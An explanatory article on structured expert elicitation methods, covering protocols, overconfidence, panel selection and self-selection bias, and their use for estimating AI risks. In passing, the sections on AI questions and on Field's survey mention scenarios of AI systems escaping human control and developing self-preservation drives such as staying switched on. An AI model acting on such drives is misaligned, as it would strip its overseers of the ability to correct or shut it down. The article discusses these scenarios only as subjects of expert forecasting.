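# Structured expert elicitation and its use on AI questions

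## What structured expert elicitation is

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgments. Governments, regulators and scientists use it when they need a number for a decision or a model but the data to estimate it do not exist. Examples include the toxicity of a new chemical in humans and the rate of chronic illness among the very old twenty years from now. An analyst writes precise questions, a small panel of experts answers them with probabilities, and the analyst combines the answers and records the process. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was the first to try to standardise the practice, in a 1975 study of reactor safety. The methods have since spread to volcanology, food safety, conservation and public health, and recently to the risks of AI.

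Without structured elicitation, decision-makers may simply take an expert's word. A minister who telephones an eminent scientist may hear that an outcome is "unlikely", which could mean one chance in three to the scientist and one in fifty to the minister. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, considers purely verbal statements of uncertainty inadequate partly for this reason. The minister also cannot tell whether this scientist is usually right. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, observe that pundits, blue-ribbon panels and high-level committees ask to be trusted for their credentials without showing a record of accurate predictions.

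Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, reserve the word "structured" for procedures that consult more than one expert, avoid free-form round-table discussion and ask only questions that someone could in principle verify. They call everything else "simply unscientific". Two of the three helped to write the standard guide to one of the structured protocols. A panel is unnecessary for quantities that scientists can measure, such as the speed of light, and can't help with subjects on which there are no measurements at all, such as the behaviour of a god. Colson and Cooke recommend targets that are measurable in theory but not in practice, and that are close to things scientists have measured. One example is the toxicity of a new substance in humans when its effect on other organisms has been measured.

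### Probabilities, quantiles and overconfidence

The probabilities in an elicitation are subjective, meaning that each one measures how strongly a person believes something, given what they know. Frank Ramsey set out this interpretation of probability in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed it. It lets people assign probabilities to events that happen only once and so have no frequency.

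O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a training exercise in which participants play a taxi driver who must take a customer 22 miles to Heathrow, a journey of 33 minutes in usual traffic. Suppose one driver, asked about next Friday evening, gives 30, 42 and 80 minutes as her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. A quantile is the value below which the quantity falls with a stated probability. She therefore sees a one in twenty chance that the drive takes less than 30 minutes, the same chance that it takes more than 80, and equal chances that it takes more or less than 42. Her 90% range, 30 to 80 minutes, extends much further above 42 than below it because a jam can add an hour, while the distance limits how much time she can save. A single best guess of 42 minutes would leave out the risk of an 80-minute drive, which matters most to a customer with a plane to catch.

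People tend to be overconfident when they give such ranges, meaning that the ranges are too narrow and contain the true value less often than the stated confidence implies. O'Hagan reports studies in which as few as 65% of people's 95% ranges contained the truth. One plausible cause is anchoring, in which people start from a best guess, work outwards and stop too soon. Experts may also feel that a narrow range looks more expert. A third possible cause is that few people have a feel for small probabilities. O'Hagan asked some participants for a journey time they were 95% confident of beating and others for a time they were "almost sure" of beating, and both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes. He warns that this was one small sample, but it suggests that many people take "95%" to mean only "very likely".

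The 65% figure may be less damning than it looks, because researchers who write quiz questions may pick quantities with surprising values, and missing those is no great fault. Ruling this out requires questions whose answers the researchers do not know either, which some elicitations include.

### Target questions and calibration questions

An expert whose 90% ranges are accurate will still miss one in ten on average, so a single miss doesn't show that an expert's ranges are inaccurate. A set of ranges gives better evidence. In Colson and Cooke's worked example, an expert with accurate 90% ranges has a 7% chance of missing three or more out of ten, and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more. Many elicitations therefore ask the panel two kinds of question. Target questions are the ones the client wants answered, and nobody yet knows the answers. Calibration questions come from the same field,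 and the analyst knows the answers or soon will.

Colson and Cooke illustrate both kinds of question with a study of the North American Great Lakes, where ocean-going ships have brought in invasive species since the St Lawrence Seaway opened. Nine specialists answered 41 target questions. Some of these asked what the region's fishing and other services would have amounted to in 2006 if the invasive species had never arrived, which nobody can ever observe. The 13 calibration questions asked for actual 2006 figures, such as pounds of fish landed commercially, which government agencies published only after the interviews. The analysts scored each expert's statistical accuracy, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly accurate judge would do that badly through bad luck. The scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45.

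The same spread appears in studies of other subjects. Across 33 studies that ended by March 2015, Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of 320 established experts scored above 0.05, the customary threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. Hanea and colleagues likewise report that credentials and peer recommendations do not correlate with the quality of people's judgments about uncertain facts. So a client has good reason to want experts tested. But the test cannot establish that an expert who does well on questions about last year's fish landings will also do well on questions about a world without the seaway. That is an assumption, and its strength depends on how similar the two sets of questions are.

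### A study from start to finish

In July 2014 O'Hagan ran a one-day workshop for a project that the UK Department of Health had commissioned on the demand for care in 2035. The client wanted to know how many long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, people aged 85 and over would have by then. The answer depended on three quantities. Population projections already covered the number of people, and good data existed on the rate of illness in 2012, so O'Hagan asked the experts only about the third, the percentage change in the rate per thousand from 2012 to 2035. The wording of a question has to be precise enough that two people who had all the facts would agree on the answer. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018), in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, advise analysts to specify the time, place, units and method of measurement, and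 to have outside specialists read the draft.

The next step is to recruit a panel, which the main protocols currently advise should have between four and ten experts. O'Hagan had five: a statistician, a director of public health, a health service officer, a policy analyst and an epidemiologist. They received a dossier of the evidence beforehand, so that recent or personal experience would not outweigh the rest of the evidence. They spent the whole morning on training, a practice question and a review of the dossier, and began the first real question at 2:15 p.m. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried one of these protocols by email, it replaced the training session with written instructions, and the answers showed that the experts had either not read the instructions or not understood them.

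Each expert then writes down a first estimate in private, so that nobody defers to a senior colleague. Facilitators, who run the session and give no estimates, commonly ask for the extremes before the best guess to guard against anchoring. In most protocols, the experts next see one another's estimates, explain their own and revise them.

Hemming and colleagues give an example of revision improving a group's estimate. They asked a panel about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one answered 0.50 or less, and the exception was so high that the group average was 10.16. After discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. The discussion clearly helped, but the improvement was so large partly because a single outlier can distort an average. The first-round median,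 which doesn't depend on how extreme an outlier is, was at most 0.50.

The analyst combines the final judgments, sends the result to the panel for approval and writes everything up. Outsiders can use the write-up to find weak spots, as O'Hagan shows with one of his own. His panel agreed on a probability of 0.2 that the rate of illness would rise by more than 4%, although only one of the five experts had individually put it below 0.25. He questioned them about this and they had reasons, but he left the exchange out of the record, and he concedes that a reader "will rightly wonder" whether the figure is defensible.

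Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months to prepare an elicitation and another two to six weeks to run it. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, cautions decision makers against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

### Three ways of combining judgments

A client usually needs one distribution, but the panel has produced several. An analyst can merge them by formula (mathematical aggregation). If one driver puts the chance of a journey over an hour at 10% and another at 30%, equal weighting gives 20%. If the first driver has earned three times the weight of the second, the result is 15%. The panel can instead reach a joint judgment through discussion (behavioural aggregation), or discuss first and then have their individual judgments merged by formula.

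The four best-known protocols divide along these lines:

- The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed, relies on a formula alone: the experts do not confer, and those who score well on the calibration questions receive more weight.
- The Sheffield framework, or SHELF, relies on discussion: the experts meet, argue and agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after listening to them.
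- The Delphi method, which began at the RAND Corporation, mixes the two: experts answer anonymously in rounds, see a summary of the group's answers in between, and may still need a formula at the end if they have not converged.
- The IDEA protocol (for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is also mixed: a facilitated discussion separates two rounds of private estimates, and a formula combines the second round with no attempt at consensus.

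The choice between a formula and discussion depends on which risks seem worse. Discussion lets a loud or senior person dominate, and groups that seek agreement tend to become overconfident. A formula avoids these problems, but without discussion experts may not learn of evidence that others in the group have noticed. O'Hagan, a developer of the Sheffield framework, adds that a weighted average is nobody's opinion, so it is unclear whose uncertainty it expresses. Formulas do have a practical advantage, because an analyst can set the weights on some calibration questions and test the combination on the rest. Hanea and colleagues point out that a consensus cannot be cross-validated this way.

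Existing evidence does not show which protocol is best. Hanea and colleagues know of no experiment large enough to compare them, and O'Hagan explains that such an experiment would need many real experts, randomly assigned to different protocols, and many questions in their own field whose answers later became known. There is also little evidence on the individual steps. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021) found a lack of empirical support for almost every choice of method it reviewed. The case for structure is strongest for private first estimates and for testing experts, and much weaker for choosing one full protocol over another.

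### Polls and tournaments

Structured expert elicitation estimates how likely an event is or when it will happen, whereas an opinion poll measures what a group of people believe. If 40% of the researchers in a poll expect some event by 2035, that result describes opinion among researchers, and the poll succeeds if its sample represents them. An elicitation panel may be tiny and unrepresentative as long as it covers the relevant knowledge. Each member also states a personal range of uncertainty, which the spread of answers in a poll cannot replace, because ten people may all say 2035 and all be very unsure.

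Forecasting tournaments, like expert elicitation, are concerned with the event being judged. In the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting competition at the University of Pennsylvania, the organisers could check participants' judgments against world events over several years. Tournaments need many questions that resolve. Because elicitation is meant largely for questions that don't, it uses calibration questions to provide some of the same checking. The developers of IDEA also combined the two methods, refining their protocol in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency launched in 2011.

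### Why AI questions are hard for the method

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends formal elicitation for AI because new capabilities and new kinds of failure have no historical record. But this also leaves experts with less evidence to reason from. A toxicologist can draw on data from other organisms, whereas some AI scenarios, such as humans losing control of an AI system, are by definition without precedent, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes. Experts have more to reason from on AI-assisted cyberattacks, since an analyst can split an attack into steps and ask how much a given capability would help with each.

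It is also uncertain who the experts are. Morgan holds that there may be no experts at predicting outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour, and the effects of AI depend on what companies, governments and attackers decide to do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop of specialists, adds that few people understand both AI development and the field where the harm would occur.

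Panellists also differ in what they mean by "catastrophe" and "human-level", so they can appear to disagree about the facts when they are only using words differently. An analyst can impose a threshold, but any threshold is partly arbitrary. For example, one question on the forecasting site Metaculus sets the threshold at 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, lists that question among its references.

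AI changes so quickly that a study that takes five months from first draft to final report may describe models that their makers have already replaced. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which applies IDEA to AI risk, partly avoids this problem by asking for a separate estimate at each of several capability levels, so the estimates can still be used after a particular model is replaced.

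Estimates of rare disasters are hard to score. If one expert gives a disaster a 2% chance by 2040 and another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen by then, the outcome barely favours either estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists checking estimates against the truth among the unresolved problems, and adds that groups of human experts diverge so much that their estimates are an uncertain baseline.

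## Choosing and balancing the panel

When nobody can check an estimate against the outcome, a client has to rely on how the experts were chosen. Analysts usually identify the knowledge that the target questions require and look for people who have it. They consider qualifications, publications and years of experience, and ask people in the field to nominate suitable colleagues. Nomination can turn up specialists an outsider would miss, but it can also fill a panel with one circle of allies. One safeguard is to ask nominators for opponents as well. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked invited AI experts to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

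A simple calculation shows why most protocols use only four to ten experts. Suppose each expert's error has a variance of 1, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ because they have read the same papers and had the same training. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 0.6 with five experts and 0.505 with a hundred. If ρ is 0.2, it is 0.36 with just five. Five experts from different disciplines can therefore give a more accurate average than a hundred from one, as long as each of the five is as competent as each of the hundred.

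Interests are harder to balance than disciplines. An analyst can ask panellists to declare their employers, funders and shareholdings, but excluding everyone with a stake in AI would rule out the people who have seen unreleased models. Anonymity helps with part of the problem. Users of the classical model publish the experts' names and affiliations but not who gave which estimate, so an employee can give a figure that would embarrass the employer. They keep a record of who gave each estimate, which the client's reviewers can inspect, but outside readers cannot tell whether the reassuring figures came from people with a financial stake.

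### Does reputation predict accuracy?

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether well-regarded experts give better answers. In 2010 they ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related subjects, ranging from novices to people with more than 40 years of experience. After brief introductions, the participants privately scored everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they expected that person to do in a test. The average score a person received from the others measured their status. The participants then answered five to ten factual questions from their own subject, discussed their answers and answered again.

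Workshop participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Their scores for themselves correlated with their colleagues' scores for them at 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most were strangers and had heard only a one-minute introduction. Similarly, in *What is an expert?*, four specialists chose their own weights for the various marks of expertise, yet gave very similar ratings to seven imaginary taxonomists, ranging from a doctoral student to the best in the world.

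However, status was a poor guide to accuracy. In the second round, the correlations between the two ranged from 0.47 in favour of the high-status experts to 0.12 against them, and none was statistically significant in either round. A workshop of 13 to 25 people is too small to detect a modest relationship, so reputation could still have some value. Five of the six second-round correlations favoured the high-status experts, and the six average about 0.2. If that average is right, status accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy, far less than the participants expected.

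Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average answer was generally at least as accurate as that of its best-regarded member. The comparison somewhat favors the group, because they used that member's answers from before the discussion and the group's from after it, and discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop.

Roger Cooke has less evidence on reputation, but it supports the same conclusion. In a few studies, experts' rankings of one another correlated negatively with their measured performance. Weighting experts by citation count performed about as well as weighting them equally. Experience did help in an early experiment by Cooke and two colleagues, where experienced people did much better than inexperienced ones on questions within their field, although the two groups did equally well on questions outside it.

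Narrower specialisation may not help further. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* reports that researchers' average Brier score, an error measure on which lower is better, was 0.61 for studies in the area where the organisers had identified them as experts and 0.52 for other studies, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers were also more optimistic about their own area, where 63% of their forecasts put the probability of success at 75% or more, compared with 51% elsewhere.

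Some analysts nevertheless build status into their procedures. In *Validation of a dual-task exercise program to improve balance and gait speed*, a Delphi study, 17 candidates rated their own knowledge. The organisers averaged each rating with a second score for how well grounded that knowledge was, and dropped the three candidates whose average fell below 0.8. *Process accident prediction using Bayesian network based on IT2Fs and Z-number* weighted 20 industrial specialists by age, education, job title and experience. Such criteria can show that a panellist is qualified to answer, but they are weak grounds for giving one qualified person more weight than another. Burgman and colleagues recommend testing people instead.

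### Who is an expert on AI risk?

A panel estimating how much damage AI-assisted cyberattacks will do in 2030 could draw on several kinds of expert. Staff at the leading AI companies know the most about what the next models will be able to do, but few of them have studied criminals. Security specialists know how attackers choose their tools and targets. Economists can estimate losses and how fast firms will buy better defences, while political scientists are better placed to judge how governments will respond. Academic machine-learning researchers understand why training methods succeed or fail and often have less money at stake than company staff, but many have no access to the largest models before release.

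Safety researchers, who study how AI systems might cause harm or escape control, know the arguments about catastrophe best. But people who think the danger is imaginary seldom choose that career, so the group's average estimate partly reflects who joined it. Superforecasters, generalists whose short-range forecasts have been unusually accurate, are practised at turning evidence into probabilities, but their record is weak evidence of accuracy about events decades away. No group has had feedback on forecasts of AI catastrophes. Burgman and colleagues note that experts may perform poorly when feedback is weak, and that weather forecasters improve because they learn within days whether they were right.

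### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest standing panel on AI belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation that studies forecasting. Since June 2025 it has put five or six questions a month to the same people, and 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult, so they recruited largely by prominence:

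- **Computer scientists (76).** The organisers invited the most-cited authors in AI, a separate group of younger authors, and the lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two leading conferences.
- **Industry staff (76).** They drew on the published lists of contributors to leading models and on technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million.
- **Economists (68).** They chose highly cited authors on technology and growth, members of an established panel of prominent American economists and people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI.
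- **Policy specialists (119).** They picked about five researchers at random from each of 62 think tanks or programmes within them.

Another 172 invitations went to people whom invited experts had recommended. For comparison, the institute also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Recruiting by prominence suits a study of what influential experts think, but Burgman's results give little reason to expect the most prominent people to be the most accurate. Murphy and colleagues plan to identify the accurate forecasters by scoring them as questions resolve.

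The four professions gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected to by chance alone. Smaller differences may exist that these groups were too small to detect. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed, but where they differed, superforecasters expected somewhat less progress. The public's forecasts differed more from the experts'. The public's median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 10% of American work hours in 2030, while the expert median was 18%.

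Forecasts differed far more between individual experts than between professions. When asked about sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, the top quarter of experts expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in most of the revenue, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%. A panel balanced by profession may therefore still be one-sided. Agreement between professions also does not show that the shared forecast is right. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, soon after the fourth survey closed, a new model scored higher on a hard programming test than the median expert had forecast for 2026.

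Questioning the same people repeatedly also helps show whether opinions have changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026, nine months after first answering, both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact. If the two surveys had used separate samples, the rise might have come from a difference in who responded. A standing panel reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people leave. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and the second.

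### How self-selection moves the median

Suppose an analyst invites 1,000 experts to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Unknown to the analyst, they fall into five groups of 200, whose members would answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 30%. If everyone replied, the median would be 5%. Suppose instead that 20% of the experts in the two highest groups reply, compared with 10% of the others. The analyst receives 40 replies from each of the two highest groups and 20 from each of the other three. The middle replies now come from the group that answers 10%, so the median is 10%.

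The survey has doubled the estimate even though every respondent answered honestly. Inviting 10,000 experts would produce the same error and make the result look more precise, because a larger sample doesn't change which kinds of experts reply.

The difference in reply rates is realistic. Murphy and colleagues compared their first-wave respondents with the people they had originally set out to recruit. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long prioritized AI risk, made up 14% of the intended group and 28% of respondents. Setting aside those who joined by recommendation, they were about 2.4 times as likely as others to take part. Murphy and colleagues deliberately defined ties broadly, including anyone whose work focused on AI safety. Staff of top AI laboratories were underrepresented, at 18% of the intended group and 8% of respondents.

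### Field's survey of the disagreement

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts about the beliefs behind their views on AI catastrophe, whose probability is informally called "P(doom)". He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied, giving a sample of 111. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the work. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with several technical terms.

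The answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Concern about catastrophic risks did not split neatly between the clusters, since 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, while 43% agreed that the risks are generally overstated.

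Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. He asked respondents about terms including "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, and it could also arise because worried people seek out the literature. Field also had respondents read one of four short passages, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and found no clear effect on their opinions. This is some evidence against his explanation, but reading for under five minutes is a weak test of it.

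Field's professional groups differed more than those in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The two sets of results are compatible because Field asked about danger, whereas Murphy and colleagues asked mainly about progress and adoption and did not treat safety researchers as a separate group. Safety researchers also made up only about 9% of Field's sample.

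### What the remedies can repair

Random sampling prevents analysts from inviting their friends, but it doesn't affect who accepts. In the worked example, the analyst invited everyone and still got the wrong median. Murphy and colleagues got completed surveys from 57 of the 1,640 industry staff on their full list (3.5%), compared with 11% of the policy researchers. Paying participants and following up with invitees may raise response rates, which would make random sampling more useful.

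Quotas guarantee each group a share of the panel, but someone has to choose the shares. Murphy and colleagues give each of their four professions a quarter of the total weight, although industry made up 36% of those invited and policy 16%. Neither the equal weights nor the invitation shares measure who knows most about AI. A quota for economists also doesn't determine which economists accept the invitation.

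Reweighting can correct the worked example completely if the analyst knows who is worried. Halving the weight of each worried reply brings the median back to 5%. In practice, analysts know only proxies for worry, such as employer or affiliations. Murphy and colleagues adjusted their panel for ties to effective altruism and top laboratories, as well as age, experience, education, gender and continent. The typical forecast did not move, and the largest shift was 0.38 of a standard deviation. This is good evidence that overrepresentation of effective altruists did not distort the panel's forecasts about progress. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of catastrophe, where worry affects the answer more directly. Reweighting also assumes that the laboratory staff who reply think like those who don't. If they differ, giving more weight to those who reply makes the error worse.

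Reporting results by subgroup avoids having to choose each group's share of the panel, since readers can see each group's answer and apply their own weights. It works best with groups larger than Field's handful of safety researchers. It can also miss the important division if the groups are professions and people within every profession disagree with each other.

These statistical corrections are little use on a panel of eight, so the analyst has to choose the mix of views deliberately. Suppose experts with one outlook put a risk at 1% and experts with another put it at 20%. Equal weighting gives 5.75% if the panel has six of the first group and two of the second, and 15.25% if it has two of the first and six of the second. The analyst's choice of whom to invite can therefore almost triple the estimate. The client would learn more from seeing the 1% and the 20% separately, with each side's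 reasons.

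## Asking for distributions and for the links between quantities

How an analyst asks for a range affects how often the range contains the truth. Formats differ mainly in which numbers the analyst fixes and which the expert supplies. The taxi driver in O'Hagan's training exercise, who estimates her Friday evening journey to Heathrow, could use any of these formats.

### Formats for a single quantity

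With fixed quantiles, the analyst chooses the probabilities and the expert supplies the values. The driver gave 30, 42 and 80 minutes as her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Analysts can compare answers directly because every expert uses the same probabilities. But experts have to understand what a 5% quantile is, and Hemming and colleagues warn that many may find this hard, particularly in remote studies.

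With fixed intervals, the analyst chooses the intervals and the expert gives a probability for each. The analyst might ask how likely the journey is to take under 30 minutes, 30 to 45, 45 to 60, or over an hour. The driver needs no statistical vocabulary, but she may take the list as a hint about how long the journey usually takes. If it had five intervals below 45 minutes and only one above, she might conclude that long journeys are rare.

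In bisection, the expert keeps dividing the possibilities into equally likely halves. The driver first names 42 minutes as the time she is as likely to beat as to exceed. She then supposes the journey takes less than 42 minutes and divides that range into two equally likely parts, perhaps at 35. She does the same for the range above 42, perhaps at 53. These three numbers are her median and quartiles. Each step requires only a judgment of equal chances, but quartiles reveal little about extremes. Reaching the 6% quantile takes four divisions, and an error in one carries over to the next.

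One remedy is to ask for the extremes first. In *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*, a European assessment of the plant bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa*, experts gave their 1% and 99% quantiles in private and agreed on a group answer before judging the median and quartiles.

In the roulette method, the expert places chips in bins to show the rough shape of a distribution. With 20 chips, each represents a 5% probability. The driver might put one chip below 30 minutes, eight in the bin from 30 to 40, five from 40 to 50, three from 50 to 60, and one each in the bins from 60 to 70, 70 to 80 and above 80. She can see the long upper tail and move chips until the shape looks right. But she can't use these chips to express a probability of 1%, so the method is better suited to journey times than to rare disasters.

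An expert using a picture of this kind may also draw only how much journeys vary and forget how little she knows. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, distinguish uncertainty about which of several possible outcomes will occur from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. If the driver has never driven this route on a Friday, her distribution should be wider than the spread of recorded Friday journey times.

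The four-step question lets the expert choose both the range and its probability. The analyst asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then asks how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Hemming and colleagues use the words "plausible" and "realistic" to discourage limits so extreme that they are uninformative. They usually restrict the confidence to between 50% and 100%, because few experts who answer 30% mean that the truth probably lies outside their range.

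For the probability of a single event, Hemming and colleagues drop the last step, which asks how confident the expert is. An expert asked whether a dam will fail by 2035 gives only a lowest, a highest and a best probability. A confidence level would be a probability that a probability is correct, which is hard to interpret. Other researchers use the terms "three-step" or "three-point" for questions about quantities where the analyst sets the confidence level in advance.

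### How much the format matters

In 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared two ways of asking people for an 80% range. In the first, people gave two numbers and were 80% sure the answer lay between them. In the second, they gave a number they were 90% sure was too low and, separately, a number they were 90% sure was too high. Both methods leave a 20% chance that the answer is outside the range, so they should produce the same ranges. The ranges contained the truth 39% of the time with the first method and 57% with the second, according to an essay that Mandelkern co-wrote.

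The change of wording therefore removed a little under half of the shortfall from 80%. Soll and Klayman attribute this to people searching their memories twice when asked two separate questions, and so finding more varied evidence. Asking for a middle value as well improved the ranges further. The ranges were still much too narrow given what people knew, in some cases only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

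Judging a range seems to be easier than producing one. In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), Winman, Hansson and Juslin asked people how likely various ranges were to contain the truth. Overconfidence almost disappeared, although people had been overconfident when they produced the same ranges for a stated probability. This supports fixed intervals and, to some extent, the four-step question, in which experts judge a range after giving it.

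Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four-step question on experts. Two groups, of 21 and 24 specialists in epidemiology and public health, predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted the populations of marine invertebrates. Over the three studies, the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time. The researchers call this a substantial improvement on earlier research, but those studies had different participants and questions, so the format may not explain all of the improvement.

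The direct comparison in the second and third studies is better evidence. There, the four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations relative to a question with a preset confidence level. That is a moderate effect, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be negligible or very large.

The common practice of asking about the extremes before the best guess has less support. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, varied only the order in three online experiments with 550 people. Some questions tested general knowledge, such as the percentage of an adult's bones that are in the head. Others had answers nobody could look up, such as how many of the other participants had petted a cat in the last three days. Putting the best guess last made no significant difference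 to its accuracy in eight of nine tests, and the order didn't affect the calibration of the ranges.

The participants were members of the public, and every answer was a percentage, so experts estimating an unbounded quantity might benefit more from being asked for the extremes first. But the earlier results that Mandel and colleagues review are no more encouraging. Soll and Klayman found that the position of the middle estimate made no difference, and a 1991 study found that people who gave a best guess first were less overconfident. Asking for the extremes first takes no extra effort, but it can't be relied on to fix ranges that are too narrow.

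A facilitator can also ask experts why they might be wrong. Hu and Simmons (2019) cite several studies in which telling people to consider alternatives or unknowns reduced overconfidence. The driver might widen her range if someone asked her to imagine that the journey had taken two hours and explain why.

### Stretching a range to a common confidence level

Four-step answers have to be converted before anyone can compare them, because one expert's range may carry 60% confidence and another's 95%. Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 10, a highest of 60, a best guess of 25 and a confidence of 70%. Hemming and colleagues would stretch each side of the range in proportion to the change in confidence. For a 90% range, the multiplier is 90/70, or about 1.29:

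- Lower limit: 25 − (25 − 10) × 90/70 ≈ 5.7
- Upper limit: 25 + (60 − 25) × 90/70 = 70

If a stretched limit is impossible, such as a negative number of animals, the analyst cuts it off at the nearest possible value.

This method assumes that each extra point of confidence widens the range by the same amount. Extended to 100%, it gives a range of 3.6 to 75, as if the expert had ruled out every value above 75. Most distributions thin out gradually, so the last few points of confidence widen the range the most. If each side of the best guess followed a normal curve, the 90% range would be 1.2 to 80.5. If the logarithm of the quantity followed that pattern, which is often realistic for things that grow by multiplication, the 90% range would be 5.8 to 100. These calculations also assume that the best guess is the median and that the remaining 30% of the probability is split equally above and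 below the expert's range, though the expert stated neither.

The upper limit can therefore be 70, 80 or 100, depending on a choice the analyst makes. This matters little to Hemming and colleagues, who use the stretched ranges mainly to let experts compare their answers on a chart before discussing them. In their experience, other methods of stretching make little difference to the charts or the discussions, and experts can correct a stretched range that misrepresents them. The choice matters much more if the stretched limits go straight into a risk model.

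Participants often ask why they should state a confidence level if the analyst is going to change it. Hemming and colleagues answer by citing Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, who found that stating one reduces overconfidence. This may be because people are better at moderate confidence levels than at high ones. Mandel and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Budescu and Du in which 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide. If experts resemble those participants, widening a 70% range to 90% is better than asking for a 90% range, but widening a 50% range would exaggerate the uncertainty.

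Stretching an expert's ranges does not correct for overconfidence, such as when 70% ranges contain the truth only half the time. In a reply to the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron argues that overconfidence is a psychological problem that no mathematical adjustment will fix consistently.

Calibration questions might in principle show how much extra stretching each expert's ranges need, but a typical elicitation has too few. An expert whose 80% ranges are perfectly accurate has only a 30% chance of capturing exactly 8 answers out of 10. With 50 questions, the chance of capturing exactly 40 is 14%, so requiring an exact match makes a well-calibrated expert more likely to fail as the test gets longer. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, designed a test that avoids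 this problem by allowing a margin of error. They still found that confirming good calibration takes more questions than a real elicitation can include, since most have fewer than 20. A short test can, however, identify very badly calibrated experts.

### Fitting a curve to a few points

A risk model usually needs a probability for every possible value, so the analyst has to fit a curve to the few points the expert supplied. The analyst usually chooses a family of curves that suits the quantity, then adjusts its parameters until the curve's quantiles are as close as possible to the expert's. A beta distribution suits proportions because it stays between 0 and 1, and a lognormal distribution suits positive quantities with a long upper tail.

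The driver's three quantiles show why the choice of family matters. An ordinary lognormal curve has two parameters, so it cannot generally pass through three points. If it passes through her median of 42 minutes and her upper limit of 80, it puts the 5% quantile at 22 minutes instead of her 30, which would require the taxi to average 60 miles an hour. Adding a third parameter, a minimum journey time, allows an exact fit. The minimum is then about 24.5 minutes, or an average of 54 miles an hour, which is plausible on an empty road.

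A curve with three adjustable parameters can often be made to pass through three points, so an exact fit is no evidence that the curve is right. The analyst can learn more by showing the expert an implication of the curve that she has not yet considered. For example, this curve gives a 1% chance that the journey takes more than 114 minutes. If the driver finds that too low because she remembers motorway closures, the analyst should change the curve. The experts on *Xylella* likewise reviewed and approved the smooth curve that the analysts had fitted to their answers.

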